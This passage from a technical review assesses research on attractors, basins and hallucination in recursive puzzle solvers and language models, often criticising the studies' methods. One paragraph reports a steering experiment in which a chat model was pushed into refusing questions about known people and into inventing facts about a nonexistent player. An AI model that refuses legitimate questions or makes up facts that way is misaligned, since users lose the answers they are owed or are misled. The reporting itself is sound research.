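Relabelling a puzzle means swapping its digits consistently, for example turning every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 3. The solution to the new puzzle translates directly back into a solution to the old one, but HRM treats each digit as an unrelated symbol, so it processes the relabelled puzzle as a new one. Nine relabelled versions were enough for a large gain. The other method ran ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved about 1,000 training steps apart. Each method took a majority vote among the runs that the halting head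 stopped and counted the remaining runs as failures.

| | Trained on hard puzzles | Trained on mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Used alone, mixed training adds 4.9 percentage points, checkpoints add 9.2, and relabelling adds 18.2. Together they add 41.9, more than the sum of their separate gains, mainly because mixed training helps much more when several checkpoints vote.

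These gains fit the idea that each variation gives the model another chance to avoid a trap, but they could arise without attractors. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle, and the halting head never stops a failed run. Ten independent runs would then solve the puzzle 65% of the time, regardless of why individual runs fail.

Ren and Liu's own results on mazes support this objection, because voting helped greatly on a task where wrong attractors were not the main problem. They repeated the analysis on Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. HRM usually found the path within a few segments and almost never plateaued for long. Competing wrong states existed but were rare, and most failures came from instability. Voting among ten checkpoints still raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, a larger gain than on Sudoku. Swapping the start and end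 of each maze raised it to 76.7% on its own, and all the methods together raised it to 93.3%.

Another way to choose among runs is to take the first one that halts. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites work by Dillon in which this rule reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme. The rule uses speed as a sign of correctness, and it too would work whether the slower runs were stuck at wrong fixed points or had not settled at all.

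### Adding noise to the Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced TRM in *Less is More* (2025). TRM replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of at most 7 million parameters, which alternately updates a working state and an answer. Its halting head is trained to predict whether the current answer is right.

Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, found quick successes, delayed successes and failures in TRM, much as Ren and Liu had in HRM. But the failures they describe oscillated within a bounded region rather than settling at a point. They use "basin" for any region where a run stays for several steps with about the same accuracy, a looser definition than the one used here.

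Random perturbations worked much better on TRM than Ren and Liu had found on HRM. Sghaier and colleagues added noise to the hidden state at every step, ran each puzzle 100 times, and kept the answer that the halting head rated highest. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.28% to 98.75%. On one puzzle that TRM had failed to solve, 8 of the 100 noisy runs found the solution and 92 stayed in the same region as before.

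Running the solver for longer was less effective than running it many times with noise. On a mixed set of pencil puzzles, 100 noisy runs of 16 steps solved 89.8%, while a single run of 1,600 steps without noise, which takes about the same computation, solved 69.4%.

Most of the benefit came from noise in the earliest steps, and schedules without noise at the start did about six percentage points worse. The noise therefore seems to work mainly by keeping runs out of bad regions, and less by freeing runs already in them. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues) goes further and uses the halting head to steer the random perturbations.

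### Most lasting failures keep moving

Many of TRM's apparent failures are unfinished runs. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM, one with attention and one with an MLP in its place, on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16.

| | Attention version | MLP version |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 16 steps | 59.2% | 74.4% |
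| Solved within 512 steps | 87.5% | 91.9% |

Both versions thus solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles they had failed at 16 steps. In the attention version, the late solutions took a median of 62 steps. The hidden state slowed sharply once it reached the solution. Of the 875 puzzles this version solved, 859 stayed solved, and the other 16 became unsolved only temporarily. On the unsolved puzzles, the state typically kept moving to the end.

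At every state Krishna and colleagues tested, including solved states, a small push in at least one direction grew at the next step. In the attention version, such a push at a solved state typically grew 28-fold, then shrank to about a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. In the MLP version, it was still almost twice its original size after 16 steps, so it is unclear whether the model would return to the solved state.

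Shi and colleagues let TRM run much longer, with an average budget of 6,400 steps per puzzle, and examined 4,320 Sudokus that one trained network still got wrong. The state had almost stopped at a wrong answer in 239 of them (about 5.5%) and kept moving irregularly in 4,073 (94%).

The 239 stationary cases are the best evidence for wrong attractors in these networks. The estimated spectral radius of the Jacobian was below 1 in every case, as it should be at an attractor, with a median of 0.92, but the estimate was numerically reliable in only 128 cases. Shi and colleagues then pushed each state in 16 random directions at each of seven sizes, the largest equal to the length of the state vector. After 64 more steps, every run gave the same wrong answer as before, and none had passed through a valid solution.

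The hidden state itself returned to its old position in 75% of trials after the smallest pushes, but in only 6.8% after the largest. This could mean that many different states encode the same wrong answer, or that the hidden state returns slowly. With a spectral radius of 0.92, about 0.5% of a displacement would remain after 64 steps, which could be enough to fail a strict test.

The failures in which the state kept moving were almost as persistent. Even after the largest pushes, only 0.13% of runs ended at a valid answer, and nearly all the states returned to the region where they had been moving. Such a region might be a chaotic attractor, which would make the failure permanent even though the state never reaches a fixed point. The runs were too short to establish this, and Shi and colleagues do not claim it.

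Randomly perturbing the model's initial state let it solve some puzzles that it never solved when its final state was perturbed instead. This worked much less often if the model had already run for just two steps.

### Changing the puzzle instead of the state

Since the puzzle is part of the update rule, changing the puzzle can remove a wrong fixed point. In one example from Shi and colleagues, each update changed the model's wrong state by less than a millionth of its length. When they wrote a tentative digit into one of the puzzle's empty cells, the next update changed the same state by 22.5%, and the model then reached the right solution.

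They also used computer-assisted proofs to show that this can happen in small networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus. As the input changes gradually, a wrong attracting fixed point meets an unstable one, and both disappear. This may explain why Ren and Liu's relabelled puzzles worked, because each relabelling gives the network a different update rule.

Shi and colleagues turned the idea into a search that tries tentative digits and equivalent versions of the puzzle, restarting the model each time. It solved 99.70% of Sudoku-Extreme without checking the answers externally. The same trained networks solved 86.0% in ordinary runs and 98.3% with the noise method of Sghaier and colleagues. But a correct tentative digit also makes a puzzle easier, so the gain does not measure how often a wrong fixed point disappeared.

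### Traps that are not attractors

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, attribute long plateaus to saddle points. They studied TRM, two other puzzle solvers and Parcae, a looped language model discussed in the previous section. They fine-tuned Parcae on arithmetic puzzles. For each puzzle, they ran the model from a grid of starting states and counted the repetitions until the answer stopped changing.

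On hard puzzles, runs from nearly identical starting states could take very different times to reach the same answer, and maps of these times had fractal patterns. The slow runs passed close to states that decoded to nearly correct answers, such as a Sudoku with a repeated digit or a maze path with a dead end. A state near a saddle point slows down but eventually leaves, so saddle points explain HRM's delayed successes better than wrong attractors do.

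These results do not show that wrong attractors are rare, because Lai and colleagues excluded from their statistics any map where fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final answer. This removes the puzzles where right and wrong attractors would compete. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) ran a similar solver from 512 random starts on 256 Sudokus and found some puzzles with both right and wrong attractors and others with only wrong ones. They show examples of each type on two-dimensional projections but do not say how common each type is.

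The Parcae experiment extends the finding about delays to a looped language model, but it does not extend Ren and Liu's finding that states can settle at wrong answers. It also used arithmetic puzzles, which have checkable solutions and are far more constrained than ordinary text.

Lai and colleagues also followed a small looped transformer as it learned to solve systems of equations with eight unknowns. Early in training, it had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, accuracy rose abruptly, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddle points, and the network's states began to converge on the true solution.

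### Training the right answer to attract

If training determines which answers are stable, a better training method might remove the wrong fixed points. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, tried this with a flow model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a solution. In training, the network receives a mixture of the two,

xₜ = (1 − t)ε + t x₁,

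where ε is noise, x₁ is the correct solution written as numbers, and t runs from 0 to 1. From this mixture and the puzzle's clues c, the network D predicts the probability of each digit in each cell.

A Flow Reasoning Model also receives its own previous prediction s. If xₜ and t stay fixed, repeating the prediction gives the update rule

s_new = D(xₜ, c, s).

The state is now a readable draft of the solution, and the aim is to make the correct solution an attracting fixed point.

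Training with such feedback usually produces s in a single pass from a mixture that contains part of the correct solution. When the model solves a new puzzle, however, s comes from many passes and can contain confident mistakes of a kind that did not occur in training. Helbling and colleagues found that the predictions then settled at wrong answers, changing less and less from one pass to the next while their error grew.

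Their remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, replaces the single-pass prediction with one from the network's own multi-step run, so the network learns to correct its own mistakes, including the small ones left in a nearly finished solution. Ren and Liu trained HRM in a similar way with simplified puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, averaged over three training runs. In Zebra puzzles, the solver must work out which attributes belong to which house. Maze-Unique contains only mazes with a single shortest path.

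| | Sudoku-Extreme | Zebra | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model | 13.1% | 62.3% | 77.6% |
| With ordinary feedback | 32.6% | 36.9% | 96.2% |
| With Fixed-Point Forcing | 99.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

The best single configuration solved 99.5% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 7 million parameters. It matched the 98.7% peak accuracy that Helbling and colleagues measured for Huang, Geng and Kolter's solver, using about 1/44 of the computation.

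Fixed-Point Forcing also made settling a sign that the model's answer was right. With ordinary feedback, the size of the last change in the prediction did not indicate whether a Sudoku answer was right (AUROC 0.50). With Fixed-Point Forcing, it separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00), because right answers settled and wrong ones kept changing. That score may rest on few errors, since the model left only about eight in every 1,000 Sudokus unsolved.

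Fixed-Point Forcing starts with a network already trained on ordinary feedback and trains it for another 100,000 steps on Sudoku. The extra training may explain part of the gain, but probably not the whole rise from solving a third of the puzzles to solving nearly all of them. Helbling and colleagues infer from the way predictions converge that the right answers are attractors. They did not test this by pushing a settled prediction away from the solution to see whether it came back.

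## A controlled experiment on memorised facts as basins

Facts in a language model are harder to study than answers to a Sudoku, because nobody knows exactly what the model has read or how often. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching a model invented facts. They conclude that learned facts form basins of attraction, and that the model hallucinates when the queried fact has no basin. The experiment shows a good deal about how adapters store facts, but it is much weaker evidence that anything attracts the hidden state.

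### 1,600 invented facts

The model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. Each fact linked an identifier such as E000836 to a random five-digit code. The 1,600 entities used 1,586 of the 90,000 possible codes, so a random guess would match some stored code less than 2% of the time.

Liang and colleagues froze the model's original weights and trained small adapters using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An adapter adds a correction BA to a weight matrix, where B has few columns and A has the same number of rows (eight in most experiments). They placed adapters in the query and key matrices (which determine the positions attention draws from), the value matrices (which determine the information it passes on), the MLPs, or all of these.

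In the "brittle" training regime, every example asked for the code in the same words. In the "robust" regime, the examples used 53 different wordings. A quarter of the examples also replaced "code" with a synonym, and a tenth began with irrelevant text. Both regimes repeated each fact 100 times.

The table gives results after brittle training. The last three columns show how often the answer contained the code in the prompt.

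| Adapter | Training steps needed | Recall in the trained wording | Code in prompt, entity not trained | Code in prompt agrees with stored code | Code in prompt contradicts stored code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 30,620 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Value | 17,240 | 100% | 92.0% | 53% | 87.5% |
| MLP | 8,260 | 100% | 39.0% | 63% | 59.0% |
| All | 7,880 | 100% | 30.0% | 20% | 40.5% |

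The MLP adapter learned almost four times as fast as the query-key adapter, which supports the view that MLPs are the main store of facts. That adapter also has more trainable parameters, since it changes three large matrices per layer. But raising the rank of the full adapter from 8 to 64 reduced the number of steps by only about 10%, so parameter count probably doesn't explain the whole difference in speed.

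### When the prompt contradicts a stored code

After brittle training, the model never gave the stored code when the prompt stated a different one. It either copied the prompt's code or wrote something that matched neither, and copying errors tended to occur in the later digits. In one example, the model with an MLP adapter copied 98255 as 98259. With adapters everywhere, it wrote 9825 and then "Fourth Ward", as if it had begun a street address. Accuracy fell from digit to digit while output entropy stayed flat, so the model's probabilities did not indicate that errors were becoming more likely.

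Liang and colleagues interpret this as competition between basins, in which the stored fact disturbs the state as the model copies. The results in the table do not fit this interpretation well. With an MLP adapter, the model copied the prompt's code in only 39% of cases when the entity had no stored code to compete with it, compared with 59% when the prompt contradicted a stored code and 63% when the two agreed. With a value adapter, the model copied less often when the codes agreed than when they conflicted. The agreement test had only 30 trials per adapter, so these gaps are uncertain. A simpler explanation is that some adapters damage copying in general.

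Robust training gave the stored facts more influence. To measure this, Liang and colleagues took the hidden state when the prompt conflicted with a stored code and compared it with two reference states, one from recalling the code and one from following the prompt. After robust training of an MLP adapter, the state stayed much closer to the stored-code reference at every digit. After brittle training, it started slightly closer to the stored-code reference and ended closer to the prompt-following one. However, they obtained the prompt-following reference with the adapter switched off, so an adapter that shifts all hidden states would also make the state look closer to the stored-code reference, even if the stored fact did not attract it.

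Well-known facts behave differently from the brittle memories. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models with sentences that contradicted facts from their ordinary training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the sentence in 97.6% to 99.1% of cases. If the model had already given its own answer, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Acceptance was also lower for facts about more popular subjects. Instructing the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate to between 6% and 71% across the five models. In the brittle models, similar instructions had little effect, and the stored code never overrode the context in 360 trials.

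Deeper basins could explain why famous facts resist contradiction, but so could higher scores for the stored answers. Assigning fixed roles to parts of a model is also risky. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which attention heads that favoured memory and heads that favoured the prompt could swap roles after a slight change in the conflict between the two sources.

### Symmetry in the Jacobian

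To link the adapters' effects to attractors, Liang and colleagues split the model's Jacobian J into a symmetric part, ½(J + Jᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(J − Jᵀ). As with the score matrix earlier, only the symmetric part acts like the gradient of an energy. For attention, they considered only the last token's effect on itself and treated the attention weights as constants. This gives

J = Σₕ aₕ Oₕ Vₕ,

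where aₕ is the weight that head h places on the last token, Vₕ is its value matrix, and Oₕ is the matrix that returns its output to the residual stream.

When all heads counted equally, J scored only about 0.02 on a measure of symmetry. Weighting them by attention raised the score to 0.64 at layer 15. Most heads in the middle layers put nearly all their attention on the first token, so they drop out of the sum, and the remaining ones tend to have symmetric products Oₕ Vₕ. A single head, with an attention weight of 0.81 and a symmetry score of 0.71, probably accounts for much of this. Models from five families showed similar peaks in the middle layers, though larger models had lower ones. (The low symmetry of decoders reported earlier concerned query-key matrices, which are a different part of attention.)

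Liang and colleagues conclude that MLPs shape the basins and that the symmetric attention heads then pull the state towards stored patterns. The symmetry score doesn't establish this pull, because a symmetric J can either shrink or enlarge differences between states. Adding Jh to the state h halves a difference along an eigenvector of J if the eigenvalue is −0.5, but makes it 50% larger if the eigenvalue is 0.5.

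They also calculated the energy for these maps, h · Jh, and tested how well it separated trained entities from untrained ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 at the first layer but only 0.65 at layer 29, where the distances between hidden states separated the two groups perfectly. The stored facts therefore do not stand out in this energy landscape.

The high score at the first layer also suggests a flaw in the design. Liang and colleagues attribute the score to the adapter's changes to the MLPs, but attention in the first layer runs before any MLP. A simpler explanation is that the digits in the entities' names could alone separate the groups, whatever the model had stored. The trained entities were numbered from 0 to 1,599, while the untrained ones in the published examples start at 2,000. Drawing both groups at random from the same range would remove this cue.

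### Hallucination as a missing basin

In this experiment, a hallucination is a code that the model gives for an entity it never learned. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the absence of a basin, whereas Akarlar attributes hallucinations to capture by one. Yet in the test mentioned earlier, 31 of 60 queries about unlearned entities ended in a stored entity's basin. Their average entropy was 0.16, compared with 0.44 for the 29 that kept wandering. A separate analysis of 100 queries at the first digit found that only 9 states had begun to approach a stored entity. Liang and colleagues explain that the digits already written would pull the state further in. On this account, "absence" describes how a hallucination starts, but about half end in capture. "Absence" is accurate only in the sense that the queried entity has no basin of its own, which is true of anything the model never learned.

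The wrong codes do not clearly support capture either. After brittle training, 26.5% of the answers about unknown entities exactly matched a stored code with an MLP adapter, and 80.5% did with rank-64 adapters everywhere. Only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the nearest stored entity, so Liang and colleagues attribute most matches to a bias in the output layer. But training never changed the output layer, so the preference for stored codes must come from the hidden states produced by the adapted layers. Those states may make common digit sequences more likely without identifying a particular entity. In one example, the model gave the code 95991 for two unknown entities.

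### The distance to the nearest stored fact

The main evidence for basins is a distance that Liang and colleagues call the margin. For each trained entity i, they average the final-layer hidden states from several wordings of the question, just before the model writes the first digit. They treat this average, mᵢ, as the centre of a basin. The margin of a query with hidden state h is its distance to the nearest centre:

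δ = minᵢ |h − mᵢ|.

The table shows the results for the MLP adapter after robust training.

| Query | Number | Correct | Average margin | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entity | 200 | 100% | 22.0 | 0.000 |
| Trained entity, new format | 50 | 100% | 34.9 | 0.000 |
| Trained entity, contradicting code in prompt | 50 | 32% | 102.2 | 0.111 |
| Unknown entity | 100 | 0% | 133.1 | 0.382 |
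| Unknown entity, code in prompt | 50 | 0% | 149.8 | 0.486 |

Over all 450 queries, the margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. The gap looks larger in practice if a threshold must reject every hallucination about an unknown entity. An entropy threshold would then also reject 99.5% of correct recalls, while a margin threshold would reject none. But this comparison depends on the single most confident hallucination. About 13% of the hallucinations had almost no entropy, and entropy separated the rest from correct recalls fairly well.

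The margin predicts the outcome much less well in conflicts. In 96% of them, the nearest centre was the queried entity's own, and no distance measured at the first digit predicted the outcome with an AUROC above 0.75. Liang and colleagues think this supports their account, which attributes conflict errors to what happens over later digits.

Recall can be perfect even when the margin is uninformative. After brittle training on 1,600 entities, the MLP adapter recalled every code in the trained wording, but the margin separated trained from unknown entities with an AUROC of only 0.434, no better than chance. With 50 entities, the AUROC was 0.988. Liang and colleagues also trained small networks of increasing width on invented associations. From the narrowest to the widest, the average margin of unknown entities rose from 1.2 to 153 times that of known ones, while accuracy on the known ones fell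 from 90% to 55%. If the margin measured how well a fact attracts the state, recall should have improved as the separation grew.

The margin can also become less reliable towards the end of the network. With another adapter, it separated trained from unknown entities perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but with an AUROC of only 0.725 at the last layer. Liang and colleagues suggest that the last layers turn the state towards the output. That is plausible, but it means the state does not simply settle near a stored fact and stay there.

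### How the natural questions were chosen as centres

Liang and colleagues tested whether ordinary knowledge has the same structure by asking the original model, without adapters, 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly. The margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.622.

This test has a serious problem, which can be seen in Appendix J of the paper. Liang and colleagues built a centre for each of the 149 questions the model had answered correctly and none for the 47 it had answered wrongly, then measured the margins of the same 196 questions. Each right answer therefore had a centre built from its own question, while a wrong answer could only be near the centre of a different question.

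This procedure could produce a perfect score even if the hidden states had no structure. Suppose all hidden states are the same distance D apart, including those from different wordings of one question. A state is then 0.58D from the average of three states if it is one of them, and 0.82D if it isn't. If the average includes the tested wording, every right answer has a smaller margin than every wrong one. The same would happen if someone chose the 149 questions at random, regardless of whether the model had answered them correctly.

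The result disappears when the centres come from other kinds of questions. With centres taken only from questions about capitals, the AUROC was 0.528 for questions about continents and 0.171 for questions about languages, where right answers usually had larger margins than wrong ones. Liang and colleagues explain that language questions occupy a different region of hidden space. In practice, one cannot use the margin to identify a fact the model knows without first verifying a closely related answer.

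Liang and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered only 59 correctly, and they again took the centres from the correct answers. Even with this advantage, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.858, compared with 0.656 for entropy. With centres from capitals, the margin's AUROC was 0.476. They suggest that a misconception can come from a "well-formed (but misleading)" basin. If so, these errors are cases of capture, which their absence account does not cover.

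### Familiarity instead of attraction

The test with invented entities has a milder version of the same problem. Only trained entities had centres, and apart from the conflict queries, the model answered correctly for every trained entity and wrongly for every unknown one. The margin may therefore measure whether an entity is familiar. Distance from the centre of the training data is already a standard measure of novelty, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains, and using it doesn't require the centre to attract anything.

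Robust training, which uses many wordings, still seems to bring the hidden states for one entity close together, since the margin stayed low for new formats and the same procedure failed after brittle training. To test whether this closeness indicates a stored fact, one could also build centres for unknown entities. If their hidden states were just as close to their own centres, the closeness would show only that the model represents the same name in similar ways.

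The paper is also inconsistent about whether the robust regime included refusal examples. One passage reports none in the training data, while another reports 1,000 examples of refusing to answer about unknown entities. If the training included these examples, it may have directly taught the model to separate known from unknown names.

Other models have a familiarity signal that requires no attractor. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found directions in the hidden states of Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Adding the direction for unknown names made the smaller chat model refuse almost all questions about unknown entities and even a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known names made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

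Familiarity is also a poor guide to truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the question, which they measured by blocking attention to the subject and recording how much the output changed. Errors that depend on the subject draw on a real association, as in "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". In Llama 3 8B, classifiers on internal states separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for errors that hardly depended on the subject. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models can be highly certain of a false answer even when they know the right one, so a missing memory cannot explain those errors.

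A better-controlled study also found that wrong answers have centres. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models questions with 62 possible answers and built a centre for each answer from questions about half of the subjects. For questions about the other half, the nearest centre late in the network matched the model's own answer in 86% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. If a model wrongly answers "Chile", its state tends to lie near the centre for Chile, so the distance to the nearest centre would not reliably reveal an error. Rana notes that such centres could also arise because the model is preparing to say the same word.

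Liang and colleagues came closest to testing for attraction when they added random noise to the input embeddings while the model wrote a code.

| Noise per component, relative to the embedding's length | Errors after robust training | Errors after brittle training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | about 4% |
| 1% | about 6% | about 91% |

Each embedding has 2,048 components, so noise of 1% per component adds a vector almost half as long as the embedding. The robust memories can therefore tolerate a lot of noise. But the test recorded only the output, and a large gap between the top logits could keep the answer the same even if the disturbance to the hidden state never shrank. The robust memories had a smaller gap (about 17, against 21), so Liang and colleagues describe them as shallower but wider basins.

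*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) probes hidden states more directly by measuring how strongly layers respond as a hidden vector rotates away from its natural direction. The response was low around natural vectors and peaked about 90° away on either side. A barrier of high response typically separated pairs of natural vectors, while synthetic vectors generally shared one region. These results are evidence for some local error correction in ordinary models, but they do not link the regions to individual facts or to wrong answers.

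### A law for confident errors

Liang and colleagues also propose a law for confident errors, which they define as wrong answers with an output entropy below 0.1. Let C be the share of wrong answers that are confident, and let Δ̄ be the average gap between the two highest logits on wrong answers. The law is

C = exp(−c/Δ̄), with c ≈ 5.9.

The derivation starts from the fact that, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, entropy falls below 0.1 once the gap exceeds about 5. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share above 5 is exp(−5/Δ̄). Fitting the data gives a constant of 5.9 instead of 5.

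For Qwen2.5-14B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Δ̄ was 3.01. The law gives C = exp(−5.9/3.01), or about 14%. The measured share was about 20%. With the model's own threshold of 4.75 in place of 5.9, the law gives 21%.

The test ran 12 instruction-tuned models, with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. With each model's own threshold, the law explained 88% of the variation across 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The three missing combinations, which include both for one model, had almost no confident errors.

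The fit is good, but it doesn't support the basin account, because the derivation doesn't use hidden states. It requires only the link between the gap and entropy, and a roughly exponential distribution of gaps. Statistical tests rejected an exactly exponential distribution for two of the three models that Liang and colleagues checked. Hidden states carry some extra information about confident errors. A classifier trained on them detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy, but this is far below the margin's near-perfect scores.

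Liang and colleagues also argue that confident errors grow with model size, because Δ̄ should rise as the cube root of the number of parameters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived this exponent for training time in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, and Liang and colleagues apply it to model size by assuming that training time is proportional to size. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the cube-root growth slowed as the network approached the distribution it was learning, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, almost stopped it.

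The prediction is close within the Qwen2.5 family, where a 28-fold increase in size should triple Δ̄ and in fact raised it by a factor of 3.5 on TriviaQA. Size is a poor predictor across families. On the same benchmark, 20.2% of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's errors were confident, compared with 6.4% for a 10-billion-parameter Falcon model.

Training after pretraining can change a model's confidence even when its size stays fixed. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions, counting wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Instruction tuning multiplied these errors by 10 to 35. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. In Mistral-7B, the wrong answer's lead in logits stayed near zero through most of the network and grew only in about the last 15%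 of the layers. Limiting the growth of this lead during preference training cut confident errors by up to 35.3%, which suggests that the training objective causes part of the overconfidence.

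## Comparing and altering the hidden states of right and wrong answers

If a basin captures a model's hidden state when it answers wrongly, its hidden states should differ between wrong and right answers, and moving a state from one group to the other should change the answer. Cherukuri and Varshney compared these states in six language models. Akarlar swapped states between right and wrong answers to the same prompt. Both studies conclude that a model hallucinates when a basin captures its state, whereas Liang and colleagues attribute hallucination to a missing basin. Simpler explanations account for most of what the first two studies found.

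### A basin around uninformative prompts

Cherukuri and Varshney's trapping theorem, described earlier, concerns a ball around a reference state μ, the average hidden state over 1,000 uninformative prompts. It assumes that every layer f in a block contracts towards this state, meaning that

|f(h) − μ_next| ≤ α|h − μ|, with α < 1,

for every state h in the ball.

Another of their theorems tries to derive the contraction from nearly even attention, which they expect when a prompt gives the model nothing specific to attend to. Its proof arrives at the factor

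α = L_norm (1 + L_attention + L_MLP),

where each L is the most by which that part of the layer can magnify a small difference. They assume that L_norm is below 1 and conclude that α is also below 1 if the ball is small enough and the attention even enough. This doesn't follow. If L_norm is 0.9 and the other two are 0.1, α is 1.08, so the bound allows differences to grow by 8% at every layer. A smaller ball brings these constants closer to their values at its centre, but those values need not be small. The proof also assumes that each layer normalises the residual stream itself, whereas the tested models leave the running sum unnormalised between layers. Contraction therefore remains an assumption that needs measuring.

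They also derive a prediction that the variance of the states for right answers, divided by the variance for wrong answers, should be at least C log(n + 1), where n is the number of acceptable answers. If C is the same for all tasks, this minimum is lowest for questions with one right answer and highest for summaries. The measured ratios are instead higher for factual questions (1.8 to 10) than for summaries (1.0 to 1.5). C may differ between tasks, but then the theorem does not predict which tasks should have higher ratios.

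### Separation without attraction

The main evidence for the basins is how well hidden states distinguish right from wrong answers. Cherukuri and Varshney separately averaged the last-token states of right and wrong answers in a labelled training set. They scored each test state by dividing its distance to the right-answer average by its distance to the wrong-answer average. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, with the layer number in brackets where it matters below.

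| Model | MuSiQue | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | FEVER | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 (1) | 0.983 (3) | 0.681 | 0.670 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.000 (3) | 0.986 (3) | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.771 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.000 (3) | 0.984 (24) | 0.663 | 0.728 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.912 (26) | 0.727 (14) | 0.508 | 0.515 | 0.607 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.704 (24) | – | – | 0.939 |
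| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.571 (0) | – | – | 0.944 |

MuSiQue contains questions that require several facts from supplied paragraphs, HaluEval pairs genuine answers and summaries with invented ones, and FEVER consists of claims to verify.

These scores do not test the theory, because the reference state plays no part in them. Any two groups of states will separate if their averages are far enough apart, whether or not either average attracts anything. The paper's table also marks whether each combination of model and task has a basin, but in practice this label means little more than that the classifier works reasonably well. Every combination with an AUROC below 0.70 lacks a basin, and every combination above 0.70 has one except Mistral on the HaluEval questions, at 0.704.

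The perfect scores on MuSiQue come from layers 1 to 3, which is too early for a basin to have drawn the states together over many layers, so a surface cue is a more likely explanation. The paper describes states recorded while the model generates text, but its prompt templates for MuSiQue and the HaluEval questions already contain an answer. If the wrong answers in a dataset tend to be longer or to end in different words, their states can differ from those of right answers in the first layers even if the model doesn't know the facts. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues warn that linear probes on single layers learn surface word patterns of this kind. Training a classifier on the text of the answers alone could test for such a cue.

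The pattern across tasks also reverses with model size. The three smaller Llama and Qwen models separate the HaluEval questions almost perfectly and TruthfulQA only moderately. In Llama 3.1 8B, separation is close to chance on HaluEval but reaches 0.944 on TruthfulQA. The larger models were tested on only 1,000 examples per task, but the two tasks' confidence intervals do not overlap in either model.

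Cherukuri and Varshney attribute low scores on TruthfulQA to several competing basins, one for each common misconception, which they say cannot be told apart from correct memories. They describe TruthfulQA as near chance in all models, but their table lists scores from 0.61 to 0.94, and up to 0.96 for a version of the distance that allows for the shape of each group. They acknowledge that their theory fails for confident misconceptions, because it assumes that hallucinations collapse to a task-independent reference state.

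### Steering that changes a classifier's score

A stronger test would move a state towards the supposed basin and check whether the answer becomes wrong. Cherukuri and Varshney moved the hidden states of right answers towards the average for wrong answers, μ_wrong, in small steps:

h_new = (1 − a)h + aμ_wrong, with a between 0 and 1.

They report that the probability of hallucination rose. But this "probability" is the output of a logistic classifier trained to distinguish right-answer states from wrong-answer states. Such a classifier computes w · h + b and converts it into a probability. Along the path above, its score is

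(1 − a)(w · h + b) + a(w · μ_wrong + b),

which moves in a straight line from the original state's score to the wrong-answer average's score. Since training gives wrong-answer states higher scores, the reported probability almost has to rise, even if the language model would not change a single word.

They also altered the states inside the model during generation, so the change could affect later layers and tokens. According to the appendix, however, this test used only five prompts, and the probability of hallucination again came from the classifier. Pushes in random directions and at right angles to the original push had less effect, but this would also be expected from a classifier that responds mainly to the difference between the two groups. Their proposed method for reducing hallucinations has the same problem, because they measured the reduction with the classifier instead of checking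 the answers.

Steering a model's hidden states can change what it writes. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering reduced hallucinations, and they train this effect into the model's weights. But such success does not imply a basin of attraction, because steering can change the answer just by changing the scores of the candidate tokens.

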